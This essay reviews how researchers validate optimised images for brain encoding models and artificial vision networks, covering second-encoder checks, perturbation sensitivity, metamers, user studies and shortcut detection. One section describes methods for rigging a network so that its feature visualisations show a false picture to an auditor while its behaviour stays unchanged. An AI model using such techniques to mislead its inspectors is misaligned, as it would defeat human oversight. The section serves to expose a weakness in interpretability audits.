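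Henderson's group found a gradient from back to front within the occipital place area, related to a scene's distance and whether it is indoors or outdoors. They also found that images optimised for a region exaggerate particular visual statistics, and suggest that these regions respond to continuous features as well as categories. The exaggeration alone is weak evidence for this, because optimising an image also exaggerates the encoder's errors. A better test would keep the category constant, using a sweep like those in the monkey experiments, where every image is a face.

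## Checks that need no new recordings

Many groups can't show their optimised images to the animal or person whose brain they modelled, for example because the recordings come from a public dataset and the volunteers are no longer available. These groups usually check an image with another encoder, or with the same encoder used differently. Such checks compare one prediction with another, so they can miss any error that both share.

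### A second encoder

The simplest substitute for a recording is to optimise an image with one encoder and score it with another. If the image relies on an error that only the first encoder makes, the second should predict a weaker response.

Chen and colleagues built this check into NeuroVolve, which they later used to make images for the amygdala. The first version, from December 2025, made images for areas of visual cortex and involved no new scans. Its search encoder is built on BLIP-2, a network trained on captioned images. The search adjusts 12,288 BLIP-2 feature values instead of pixels, and a diffusion model then turns those values into a picture. The scoring encoder uses CLIP, another network trained on captioned images, and takes the finished picture as its input.

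The CLIP encoder predicted stronger responses to the best generated images than to the best photographs. This helps to rule out a failure in which the search reaches a combination of feature values that no picture has. The BLIP-2 encoder's high prediction would then apply to those values but not to the image made from them.

The comparison is not fully independent, because the CLIP encoder also chose the images. In the 2026 revision, the group generated 1,000 images per region for each person and kept the 100 that the CLIP encoder ranked highest. They then compared the encoder's predictions for these images with its predictions for the 100 photographs it ranked highest. This selection favours images for which the CLIP encoder predicts too large a response. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not an independent validation. A third encoder could score the selected images, or the group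 could report the CLIP encoder's average prediction for all 1,000.

Even without this selection, the check depends on how independent the second encoder's errors are from the first's. If the two encoders' errors are equally large on average and have a correlation of $\rho$, then when the first overpredicts the response to an image by $E$, the second will overpredict it by $\rho E$ on average. In the earlier example of choosing the best of 10,000 images, the top prediction averaged 4.3 and the true response 3.4. A second encoder with independent errors would predict 3.4 for that image on average, revealing the full overprediction of 0.9. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, it would predict 4.2 and reveal only about 0.1 of the overprediction.

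Chen and colleagues do not report this correlation, but there are reasons to expect it to be high. They fitted both encoders to the same people's scans, so both could have learned the same noise. They also used the same photographs for both, so any coincidence in them, such as hair appearing with faces, could bias both encoders. Fitting the encoders to separate halves of the scans would make the noise independent, but the encoders would be somewhat less accurate. Splitting the scans would not remove the coincidences or supply features that both backbones lack.

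Similar scores on photographs do not show how alike two encoders are. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) compares digital twins of mouse V1 that were trained on the same data but have different architectures, and finds that prediction accuracy does not fully characterise their internal representations.

In Chen's group's study, images optimised for the face area differed between people, with baby faces for one person and text-like patterns for two others. The group also tested whether pairs of people with similar generated images had similar favourite photographs, based on their measured responses. The correlation was 0.58 in the face area (p = 0.015) but only 0.22 over all six regions (p = 0.055). Measurement noise probably weakened the relationship, but shared noise could also have strengthened it, because the favourite photographs came from the set used to fit the encoders. Using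 the 1,000 photographs kept out of fitting would avoid this shared noise.

The later amygdala experiment gives some idea of how far a second encoder's predictions can be trusted. A CLIP encoder was used to select those images too, and the responses measured in the scanner were stronger than those to the starting photographs but not stronger than those to the best photographs.

### Tiny changes to photographs

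Another check is to measure how much an encoder's prediction changes when a photograph changes very slightly. McNeal and Ratan Murty, in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, define an encoder's sensitivity as

$$s = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|\hat r(x+\delta)-\hat r(x)\big|$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the photograph $x$, and $\|\delta\|$ is its size, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Most of the tests used a limit $\varepsilon$ of 5. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of this size alters each pixel by about 1.3 per cent of the brightness range. A pilot experiment suggested that people could not see changes this small.

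The encoders modelled the face, body and scene areas of four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset. Their 14 standard backbones were eight convolutional networks, three vision transformers and three networks trained on images and text. Other encoders used versions of ResNet-50 with different strengths of adversarial training.

The encoders' scores for predicting responses to held-out photographs typically differed by about 3 per cent of the best score. Their sensitivity to small changes in the image varied far more. For one standard encoder of the face area, an almost invisible change to a photograph of a face moved the prediction far outside the expected range, while shuffled noise of the same size had little or no effect. Encoders with robust backbones were much more stable, and BLIP-2 was among the more stable of the standard ones.

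McNeal and Ratan Murty argue that sensitivity is a better criterion than accuracy because it separates the encoders more clearly. But that separation doesn't by itself show which encoder is most like the brain. That depends on how sensitive the brain is, and they did not measure brain responses to the altered photographs. They assume instead that a change people can't see should barely affect the brain.

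Monkey recordings give some reason to doubt this assumption. Gaziv's and Cowley's groups strongly changed neurons' firing with image alterations that people could hardly see. Those alterations may have been larger than the ones used in this check, and a voxel averages many neurons, whose changes could cancel out. The assumption may therefore hold for fMRI, but an encoder could also be too stable, with predictions that change less than the brain's responses do.

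The small training set may explain part of the fragility. McNeal and Ratan Murty used 485 photographs for fitting and kept 515 for testing. If the regression account is right, fitting to so few photographs produces noisy weights on features that rarely vary, and a small pixel change can have a large effect through those features. The dataset contains many more photographs per person, so refitting the encoders to more of them would test this explanation without new scans.

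They also applied the changes designed for one encoder to the others. Changes designed for a standard encoder had little effect on any other encoder, standard or robust. The most sensitive directions of two standard encoders had a cosine close to zero. A picture of this size has 150,528 pixel values, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so the sensitive directions were close to unrelated.

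These results show that at least 13 of the 14 standard encoders are wrong about at least one of the altered photographs. One encoder predicts a large change in response and the others predict almost none, but the voxel has only one average response to each picture.

In another test, the researchers increased each change to an image until it moved the source encoder's prediction by a set amount. Robust encoders needed larger changes, and these also affected other encoders, especially other robust ones. Noise of the same size had less effect, so size alone doesn't explain the result. The changes were visible and made sense for each area. Those for the face area made pictures more or less face-like, and those meant to raise the scene area's response turned people into parts of the background.

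Any encoder that has learned that the face area responds to faces should predict a stronger response to a more face-like picture, so the transfer is weak evidence on finer questions, such as whether the area responds to outlines or skin texture. The robust backbones also share an architecture and a training method, so they may share errors. Better evidence for robust encoders comes from the monkey experiments in which images optimised with them controlled the activity of real neurons.

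### Different images with the same predicted response

Searching for the strongest response can expose a feature that the encoder wrongly uses, but not one that it wrongly ignores. In the earlier example, a neuron responded to shading and grain with weights of $(1, 2)$, while its encoder had weights of $(1, 0)$. The encoder predicts a response of 1 to pure shading and to the same shading with one unit of grain added, but the neuron's response rises from 1 to 3 when the grain is added.

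Two different images with the same predicted response are called metamers of the encoder. If the brain responds differently to them, the encoder has missed a difference between the images that affects the brain's response.

Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, made metamers that several encoders had to agree on. They took 80 image classifiers from 15 families of similar architectures and used each one to build encoders of V1 and V4 in eight people, 1,280 encoders in all. For each photograph $x_0$, they started from noise and searched for an image $x$ that minimised

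$$L_F(x)=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{m\in F}\frac{\|\hat r_m(x)-\hat r_m(x_0)\|^2}{\|\hat r_m(x_0)\|^2}$$

$F$ is one family of encoders for the same person and area, $|F|$ is the number of encoders in it, and $\hat r_m$ lists encoder $m$'s predictions for every voxel. When $L_F$ is zero, every encoder in the family predicts the same responses to the new image as to the photograph.

The group made 9,000 of these images with three people's encoders and tested them on encoders from every family and all eight people. They scored the difference between the predictions for the metamer and the photograph on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 is the average for two unrelated photographs. The difference averaged 0.087 for encoders in the family that made the image and 0.413 for encoders in other families. Several encoders from one family can therefore predict almost identical responses to two images while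 encoders from other families predict clearly different responses.

Changing the person mattered much less than changing the family. Of the 96 sets of comparisons, 84 tested the images on encoders fitted to a different person than the encoders that made them. Even if the error in the other 12 sets had been zero, the average within-family error for a different person could not have exceeded 0.10. People's visual areas are similar, so their encoders should agree to some extent. But the much larger error between families suggests that encoders of different people can agree largely because they share a type of backbone.

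Images often transferred better from one family to another than in the reverse direction. In one person's V4, images made with the VGG family worked relatively well for other families, but images made with other families worked poorly for VGG. MobileNet showed the opposite pattern. VGG encoders may depend on more of an image's content, so that matching their predictions preserves more of it. Alternatively, the search may have been harder for some families than others, since they contained between 1 and 15 networks.

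Ono and colleagues did not show the metamers to people or measure brain responses to them, so the results don't show which family is closest to the brain. The search also had no constraint to keep the images natural, and the encoders may disagree less about images that look more like photographs. Scanning people while they view a photograph and its metamers from each family would show which encoders ignore the same differences as the brain.

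### Encoders that score their own images

Some studies use the same encoder to form a hypothesis about what a neuron prefers and to test it. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, using digital twins to describe macaque neurons in words. For each neuron, they ranked 1.2 million photographs by the twin's predicted response. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a language model that also accepts images, had captioned each photograph in detail, and it summarised the captions of the top 15 in a short description. For one V4 neuron, it described a prominent, high-contrast, eye-like feature. For neurons that fire steadily enough for a drop to be visible, it also described the bottom 15.

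An image generator then produced new pictures from each description, and the same twin predicted the neuron's response to them. The group rotated, resized and moved each picture to get the most extreme prediction, and did the same with random photographs as a baseline. The table gives the percentage of neurons whose best picture reached the stated range of predicted responses to photographs.

| Area | Range | Neurons | Pictures from the description | Random photographs |
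|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | Top 5% | 205 | 96.1 | 8.8 |
| V4 | Top 1% | 205 | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| V4 | Bottom 5% | 166 | 97.6 | 13.3 |
| V1 | Top 5% | 438 | 96.1 | 8.1 |
| V1 | Top 1% | 438 | 80.6 | 0.7 |
| V1 | Bottom 5% | 343 | 56.6 | 23.5 |

The descriptions clearly capture much of what drives the twins, although the top 5 per cent (60,000 of the 1.2 million) is an easier target than the 15 photographs behind each description.

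These percentages are weak evidence that the twins are right, because the process never checks the twins against the neurons' actual responses. If a twin wrongly relies on fur, its top photographs will show furry animals, the description will mention fur, the generator will draw fur, and the twin will predict a strong response.

Lad and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their results on the twin rather than on real neurons, and that their models may share biases because many learned from similar photographs. They argue that shared biases alone can't explain the results, since random photographs mostly failed when tested on the same twin. That argument addresses a bias that raises predictions for all photographs alike, but not an error in one neuron's twin, such as a false response to fur, because most random photographs contain no fur and would fail anyway.

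Their other defence is that they kept only neurons whose average responses the twin predicted with a correlation above 0.4, and that optimised images from a similar V4 encoder had worked in monkeys. This makes large errors less likely. The V1 descriptions also mention oriented edges and fine or coarse patterns, which fits decades of recordings. This agreement supports the method for V1 as a whole, but checking the description of an individual neuron would require its measured response to such patterns.

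The same circularity is harder to defend when the encoder is inaccurate. Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, fitted encoders to the scans of 20 people who watched the film *500 Days of Summer*. The backbone was EmoNet, a version of AlexNet retrained to recognise the emotional content of scenes. Predicted and measured amygdala responses correlated at an average of 0.046, which corresponds to about 0.2 per cent of the variance. Noise must account for some of the rest.

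Jang and Kragel then used an image generator to make pictures for four parts of the amygdala and scored them with the same encoders. For three of the four parts, the encoders predicted a stronger response to pictures made for that part than to other pictures. A classifier correctly identified which part a picture was made for in 70 per cent of cases. When they instead divided the amygdala's voxels into four random groups, the figure fell to 27 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

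The random groups show that the differences between pictures depend on where the voxels are and don't simply come from EmoNet. The differences may still not be visual preferences, because everyone watched the same film, with sound. If one part of the amygdala responded to music that played during brightly lit scenes, every person's encoder could wrongly link its response to brightness. Scans of people watching a different film would help expose this error.

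Jang and Kragel also tested the encoders on two standard sets of photographs that people had rated for pleasantness and emotional intensity. Predicted amygdala responses rose slightly with pleasantness but did not follow intensity. This is a better test than using an encoder to score its own pictures, because the ratings come from outside the encoder. But the result doesn't establish that the amygdala itself follows pleasantness, because EmoNet's features already carry emotional information and encoders of visual cortex followed pleasantness more closely than the amygdala encoders did.

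### Breaking the circle with existing measurements

Measuring the real response to the optimised image would be the most direct way to avoid relying on the model to validate itself. When that isn't possible, researchers can compare the encoder's predictions with existing measurements that weren't used to fit it. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) does this for TRIBE v2, an encoder that predicts fMRI responses to video, sound and language. The paper simulates standard experiments for locating brain areas, such as those that respond to faces, and compares the predicted activity with volunteers' average responses in a public dataset.

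Published results can serve the same purpose. In *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026), researchers used TRIBE v2 to simulate an experiment on how people read two kinds of chart, then checked whether the predicted differences had the same direction as the published ones. They point out that a match would not independently confirm the original finding, because they use the published result as the benchmark for testing the encoder.

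Lad's group could use stored recordings in a similar way. People who had not seen the neural data could rate how well each held-out photograph fits a neuron's description, and the group could correlate these ratings with the neuron's recorded firing. If the twin had wrongly predicted that the neuron prefers fur, the correlation would tend to be low. The test would be weak for features that rarely appear in the held-out photographs, which are also the ones for which an encoder is most likely to be wrong.

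When two encoders predict different average responses from the same voxel to the same image, at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which one, and both may be wrong. But it does identify an image worth testing if a new recording ever becomes possible.

Agreement between encoders is harder to interpret because they can share an error. Ren and Bashivan found that averaging 25 predictions for V4 barely improved accuracy on synthetic images, which suggests shared errors are common. Suppose 40 of 100 optimised images are artefacts and a second encoder correctly approves the other 60. If it shares the error behind a fifth of the artefacts, it will also approve 8 of them, and 12 per cent of the approved images will be artefacts. If it shares the error behind four-fifths, it will approve 32 of them, and the proportion will be 35 per cent, not much lower than the 40 per cent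 before the check.

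## Artificial networks, whose responses can be computed exactly

When the system under study is an artificial network, the search for an optimised image needs no encoder. It follows the unit's own gradient, and anyone with the network can compute the unit's response to the finished image exactly. But people usually want to use the image to explain how the unit responds to ordinary photographs, and the search can produce an image very unlike any photograph.

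Researchers who study artificial networks call optimised images feature visualisations. Much of the evidence about them comes from one method, by Olah and colleagues, and one network, Inception-V1, an image classifier that predates vision transformers.

### Changing the image but not the behaviour

A unit's responses to photographs do not determine what its optimised image looks like. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this by altering networks on purpose. They took two units from the last layer of Inception-V1, one that responds to feathers and one that responds to doughnuts. They also trained a small extra network to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images from any stage of a visualisation search. They then combined the three into a new unit with the response

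$$A = \max(0,\; D - kE) + \max(0,\; F + kE - k)$$

Here $F$ and $D$ are the responses of the feather and doughnut units, $E$ is the output of the extra network, and $k$ is a constant larger than either unit's response. For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so the first term is zero and the second equals $F$. During a search, $E$ is 0, so the first term equals $D$ and the second is zero. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its optimised image shows a doughnut.

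The group did this throughout the last layer, so that each class had another class's optimised image. The network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. This loss came from the extra network, which was correct on 99.5 per cent of held-out images. In another version, the optimised image was the Mona Lisa.

Their second method needs no extra network to detect optimisation. Optimised images usually drive a unit much harder than photographs do, so the group added filters with a threshold above the strongest response to photographs. These filters output zero for photographs but dominate the response during optimisation. In a ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units of one layer almost the same optimised image without changing the network's accuracy.

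Both methods assume that someone who controls the network wants to mislead, and that the person checking it uses a known search and doesn't inspect the architecture, where the added parts would be visible. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for added parts by retraining the network's existing weights. This also worked on vision transformers, and the paper proposes a defence. An auditor who relied only on optimised images could therefore accept a false account of someone else's network.

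### Comparing activity layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues also designed a check for ordinary networks, which have not been altered to deceive anyone. If an optimised image for the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. The check assumes that photographs of the same class share features, such as paws, and so activate similar units.

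For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activity evoked by two images. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class, pairs from different classes, and pairs made up of an optimised image and a photograph from its class. If the average correlations are $s_{\text{same}}$, $s_{\text{diff}}$ and $s_{\text{opt}}$, the layer's score is

$$\frac{s_{\text{opt}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

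A score of 1 means the optimised image resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

The score stayed near zero through the first two-thirds of Inception-V1 and rose only in the last third. In many of the middle layers, an optimised image of a cat resembled a photograph of a cat no more than a photograph of a flower or a pizza did. Differences in edges and colours would matter little, but some of these layers contain units that respond to parts of objects, and an image that explained the network's behaviour should match the photograph of a cat there.

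Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images, which is a broad claim to base on ten classes, one network and one visualisation method. They chose last-layer units because the class each one responds to is known, so the result may not hold for units in the middle of the network.

The similarity measure may also have lowered the scores, because it compared activity position by position. Optimised images often repeat a feature across the whole picture, so an image with cat faces in unusual places could contain the right features and still correlate poorly with photographs. Comparing each filter's average response over the whole picture would remove this problem. The score is also unstable where $s_{\text{same}}$ and $s_{\text{diff}}$ are close, although the group left out layers where the two differed by less than 0.01.

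Passing the check would not prove that an image is a good explanation. Photographs that strongly activate a unit pass easily because they are natural images, but they may not show which of their features activate it.

### What the extremes leave unknown

The same paper proves that the images with a unit's lowest and highest possible responses cannot guarantee good predictions for other images. The proof assumes that pixel values and responses lie between 0 and 1. The viewer knows these extreme images and their responses, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, and may use any rule to predict the response to other images.

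Always guessing the midpoint of the two responses is never wrong by more than $(f_{\max} - f_{\min})/2$. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any unit, there is another possible unit with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least that amount on some image. This holds for neural networks in general, and even for piecewise linear or monotonic functions. For the same kinds of function, no rule can be guaranteed to tell whether a response is closer to the maximum or the minimum, unless the response never varies.

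Two pixels are enough to see the problem. Suppose that two units respond to pixel values $x_1$ and $x_2$ as follows:

$$f_1 = 0.1 + 0.9x_1 - 0.1x_2, \qquad f_2 = 0.9 + 0.1x_1 - 0.9x_2$$

Both units have a response of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and 0 when the colours are reversed, so their optimised images are identical. But when both pixels are white, the first unit's response is 0.9 and the second unit's is 0.1, because the first unit depends mainly on the first pixel and the second unit on the second pixel.

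The images match because every pixel moves all the way to black or white, whether its weight is large or small. If the image's length were limited instead, as in the earlier example of shading and grain, each unit's best image would be proportional to its weights, and the two images would differ. Geirhos and colleagues note that changing the constraint can distinguish linear units in this way. It doesn't work for units in general, because a nonlinear unit can respond in almost any way to images other than its best one.

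These worst-case results show that a misleading unit is possible for every rule. The group leaves open how often training produces one. The results also don't favour photographs over optimised images. The group expects similar limits to apply to photographs, because two units can share their five most activating photographs and still respond differently to the rest.

The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand. To test this, the group started searches from photographs for 84 units of Inception-V1 and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. They then compared these measurements with existing data on how well people could interpret the units. Units with less turning at the start of the search tended to be easier to interpret (rank correlation −0.36). How far the whole search strayed from a straight line had almost no correlation with interpretability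 (0.02). The group regards the result as preliminary.

### Can people predict a unit's response?

The theorems allow optimised images to be useful in practice, and two experiments measured how useful they are. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict which of two photographs would activate a unit more strongly. One photograph came from the top of the unit's activation range and the other from the bottom. The network's response determined the right answer.

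Before answering, people saw reference images for the unit, nine that produced very high responses and nine that produced very low ones. These were either optimised images or photographs. In the first experiment, ten people familiar with such networks judged 45 units from layers throughout Inception-V1. Each unit was the average response of one filter over the whole picture. A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 other units, varied the number of reference images.

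Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. In one copy the square reduced the unit's response as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. People had to choose the copy that produced the higher response. They recruited 50 people online for each of five conditions, which differed in the reference images shown.

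| Task | No reference images | Optimised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, 18 references (first experiment) | Near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Choose between two photographs, 18 references (second experiment) | Not tested | 72% | 91% |
| Choose between two photographs, one reference | Not tested | 65% | 73% |
| Choose between two covered copies, nine references | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

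Guessing would give 50 per cent in every row. In the first task, optimised images clearly helped, but photographs helped more and made people faster and more confident. Experts did no better than other people, and choosing units that looked easy to interpret made no significant difference.

Photographs may have had an advantage in this task because people also had to judge photographs, chosen from the same extremes. Someone who has seen nine photographs of birds on branches can pick out a tenth without knowing whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of an explanation is to predict responses to natural images. That is a fair defence of the task, but people can score well on it without knowing which feature causes the response.

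The covered copies test this more directly, because both come from the same photograph. Optimised images did no better than photographs here, although they should have had an advantage if they isolate the causes of a unit's response, as Olah and colleagues argued. Showing optimised images and photographs together did not help significantly more, and neither did blurring everything in a photograph except its most important patch.

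Seeing reference images helped only a little. People scored 60 per cent without them, and the images closed less than a fifth of the gap between that and a perfect score. The simple rule of choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63 per cent, as did choosing the copy whose square covered the area with less contrast. Careless answers are unlikely to explain these results, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher.

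The photographs' large lead in the first task also disappeared in the second. Much of that lead probably came from matching the general content of pictures, although the tasks differed in other ways. A fixed-size square may also cover only part of the relevant feature, which would make the second task harder with any reference images.

Optimised images may be hard to use partly because they differ so much from the photographs people have to judge. In the first study, the optimised images activated units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimisation when a unit's response matched its response to the best photographs, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly any recognisable features.

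### Newer methods and newer networks

Later methods are designed to keep the optimised image closer to photographs. One of them, MACO, represents a picture as a sum of waves. It fixes the strength of each wave at its value in a typical photograph and changes only how the waves line up. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a version of the covered-copies experiment with 174 people and three networks, including a vision transformer. People saw MACO images, images from Olah and colleagues' method, or none. Both the type of image and the network significantly affected how often people chose correctly. The experiment did not test photographs as an aid, so it doesn't show whether newer optimised images now help people more than photographs do.

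*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses reference photographs, either of a class or of whatever activates a unit strongly, instead of maximising the response. It changes an image until the responses in several layers have about the same distribution as they do for the photographs. A filter that responds to eyes, for example, should respond strongly in only a few places, which makes the search less likely to cover the picture with eyes.

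One study made images for ImageNet classes and tested whether two networks could identify the class. It tested the ResNet-50 used to make the images and CLIP, which was not used to make them.

| Images | Identified by ResNet-50 | Identified by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues' method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion, which also uses statistics of photographs | 100% | 29.9% |
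| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly | – | 69.1% |

The figures in the second column are low because, in most images from the older searches, some other class unit responded more strongly than the right one, even though the searches directly increased the right unit's response. VITAL also did much better than the older methods on vision transformers. In a study with 58 people, participants rated VITAL's images as better matches for a class name or a set of photographs, and their own descriptions of the images were closer to the right class.

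However, a more recognisable image does not necessarily explain a unit better. The ratings and descriptions show how well people recognised what the images depict, not how well they could predict a unit's response. Görgün and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice study that followed the protocol used to test MACO, and VITAL did best there too. But VITAL takes its statistics from photographs, so whatever usually accompanies an object could appear in the image even if it has no effect on the network. To limit this for units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues weight each feature by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit. The image then depends on the quality of that estimate as well as on the choice of photographs.

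VITAL images would also have an advantage in Geirhos and colleagues' layer-by-layer check, because the search already matches activity in some of the layers. A fairer test would measure similarity in layers the search did not use.

Researchers have also studied directions in a layer's activity, which are particular combinations of many units and may correspond to concepts. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses Olah and colleagues' method to find images that produce activity as closely aligned as possible with such a direction. For six concepts, including boats, cats and pool tables, the images showed exaggerated features related to the concept. This is a judgement by eye, and an image that looks like a boat could still leave out something else that the direction responds to.

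### Images that expose a shortcut

Optimised images can also reveal spurious features that a network really does use, because they accompany a class without being part of it.

In the best-known case, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka at Google (*Inceptionism*, 2015) searched for images that a classifier would label as dumbbells. The resulting images contained dumbbells, but with muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it, but their post reports no test of this possibility.

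Several tests could have confirmed different parts of the suspicion. Painting out the arms and recomputing the response would show whether the arms contributed to it. Comparing the network's responses to photographs of dumbbells on a rack and photographs of people lifting them would show whether it depends on arms in ordinary pictures. Counting how often arms appeared in the training photographs of dumbbells and in the other training photographs would test the proposed cause. The optimised images alone show only that a picture with arms can produce a high response.

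Nguyen and colleagues ran a removal test by erasing the bird from a photograph of a bird on a branch. Because the picture was otherwise ordinary, the result is better evidence of a shortcut than the optimised images of bare branches that prompted the test.

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, searched for shortcuts on a much larger scale. They examined the layer just before the class units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they selected the five features that contributed most, measuring contribution as a feature's average activation multiplied by its weight. This gave 1,160 feature-class pairs.

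Five online workers judged each pair. They saw the five photographs that activated the feature most strongly, heatmaps showing where in each photograph it responded, and versions of the photographs optimised to increase its activation. They decided whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. A majority judged 160 of the features to be something other than the main object. These features came from 93 classes, and three of those classes (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt) had no features that were judged part of the main object.

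Much of the evidence came from photographs and heatmaps, and optimised versions of the photographs helped when that evidence was ambiguous. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires in front of it. Optimising the photograph strengthened the wires, which suggested that the feature responded to the wires and not to the cougar.

Singla and Feizi then checked whether five photographs were enough to identify a feature. For each of the 160 spurious features, they took the 65 photographs in the class that activated the feature most. New workers compared the top five of these with the bottom five, and for 152 features (95 per cent) the majority said that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both. This confirms that the labels apply to more than the first few photographs, but it does not show that a classifier relies on the features.

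To test that, they added noise to the highlighted regions:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $z$ is random noise, $\sigma$ sets the noise's strength, and $m$ is the heatmap, with values from 0 to 1. The symbol $\odot$ means that each pixel's noise is multiplied by the heatmap's value there, so the noise is strongest where the feature responds most. They chose a strength that left the photograph's contents recognisable.

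The class "drake", a male duck, gave one of the clearest results. A standard ResNet-50 identified 95.4 per cent of the original photographs. Adding noise to any spurious feature, such as the water, reduced this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to any feature of the bird reduced it by at most 4.6. Water could have received more noise because it covers more of a typical picture than a duck's head does, so Singla and Feizi repeated the comparison with similar total amounts of noise and found similar trends.

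In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some feature of the object. These figures don't show how common shortcuts are in ImageNet as a whole, because the group chose many of the classes for their unusually high or low accuracy. The method also finds only features that a heatmap can locate and examines only five per class.

The result of a removal test can depend on what replaces the feature. Singla and Feizi used noise instead of filling regions with black, because a black patch is unfamiliar to the network and could reduce accuracy for that reason alone. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) measured how much such choices can matter in an artificial model of fly vision, although it did not use optimised images. The model has 604 types of connection, and Dhawan could remove each one and compute the exact effect on the model's behaviour.

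Dhawan used these exact effects to evaluate a quick method for estimating which connections matter. When the true effects came from replacing a connection's signal with its average value, estimates designed for that replacement had a rank correlation of 0.87 with them. Estimates designed for switching the connection off had a correlation of only 0.13 with the same effects, so an explanation that is accurate for one kind of removal can be nearly useless for another.

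The study also found that explanations differed between 50 trained copies of the model. A search for a small set of cell types that could reproduce a particular pattern of motion responses succeeded in 25 of them. A shortcut found in one image classifier may likewise be missing from another. This problem affects Singla and Feizi's evidence less, because they found the features in an adversarially trained network and confirmed their effects in standard ones. Across four standard networks, adding noise to spurious regions reduced average accuracy about as much as adding it to the objects.
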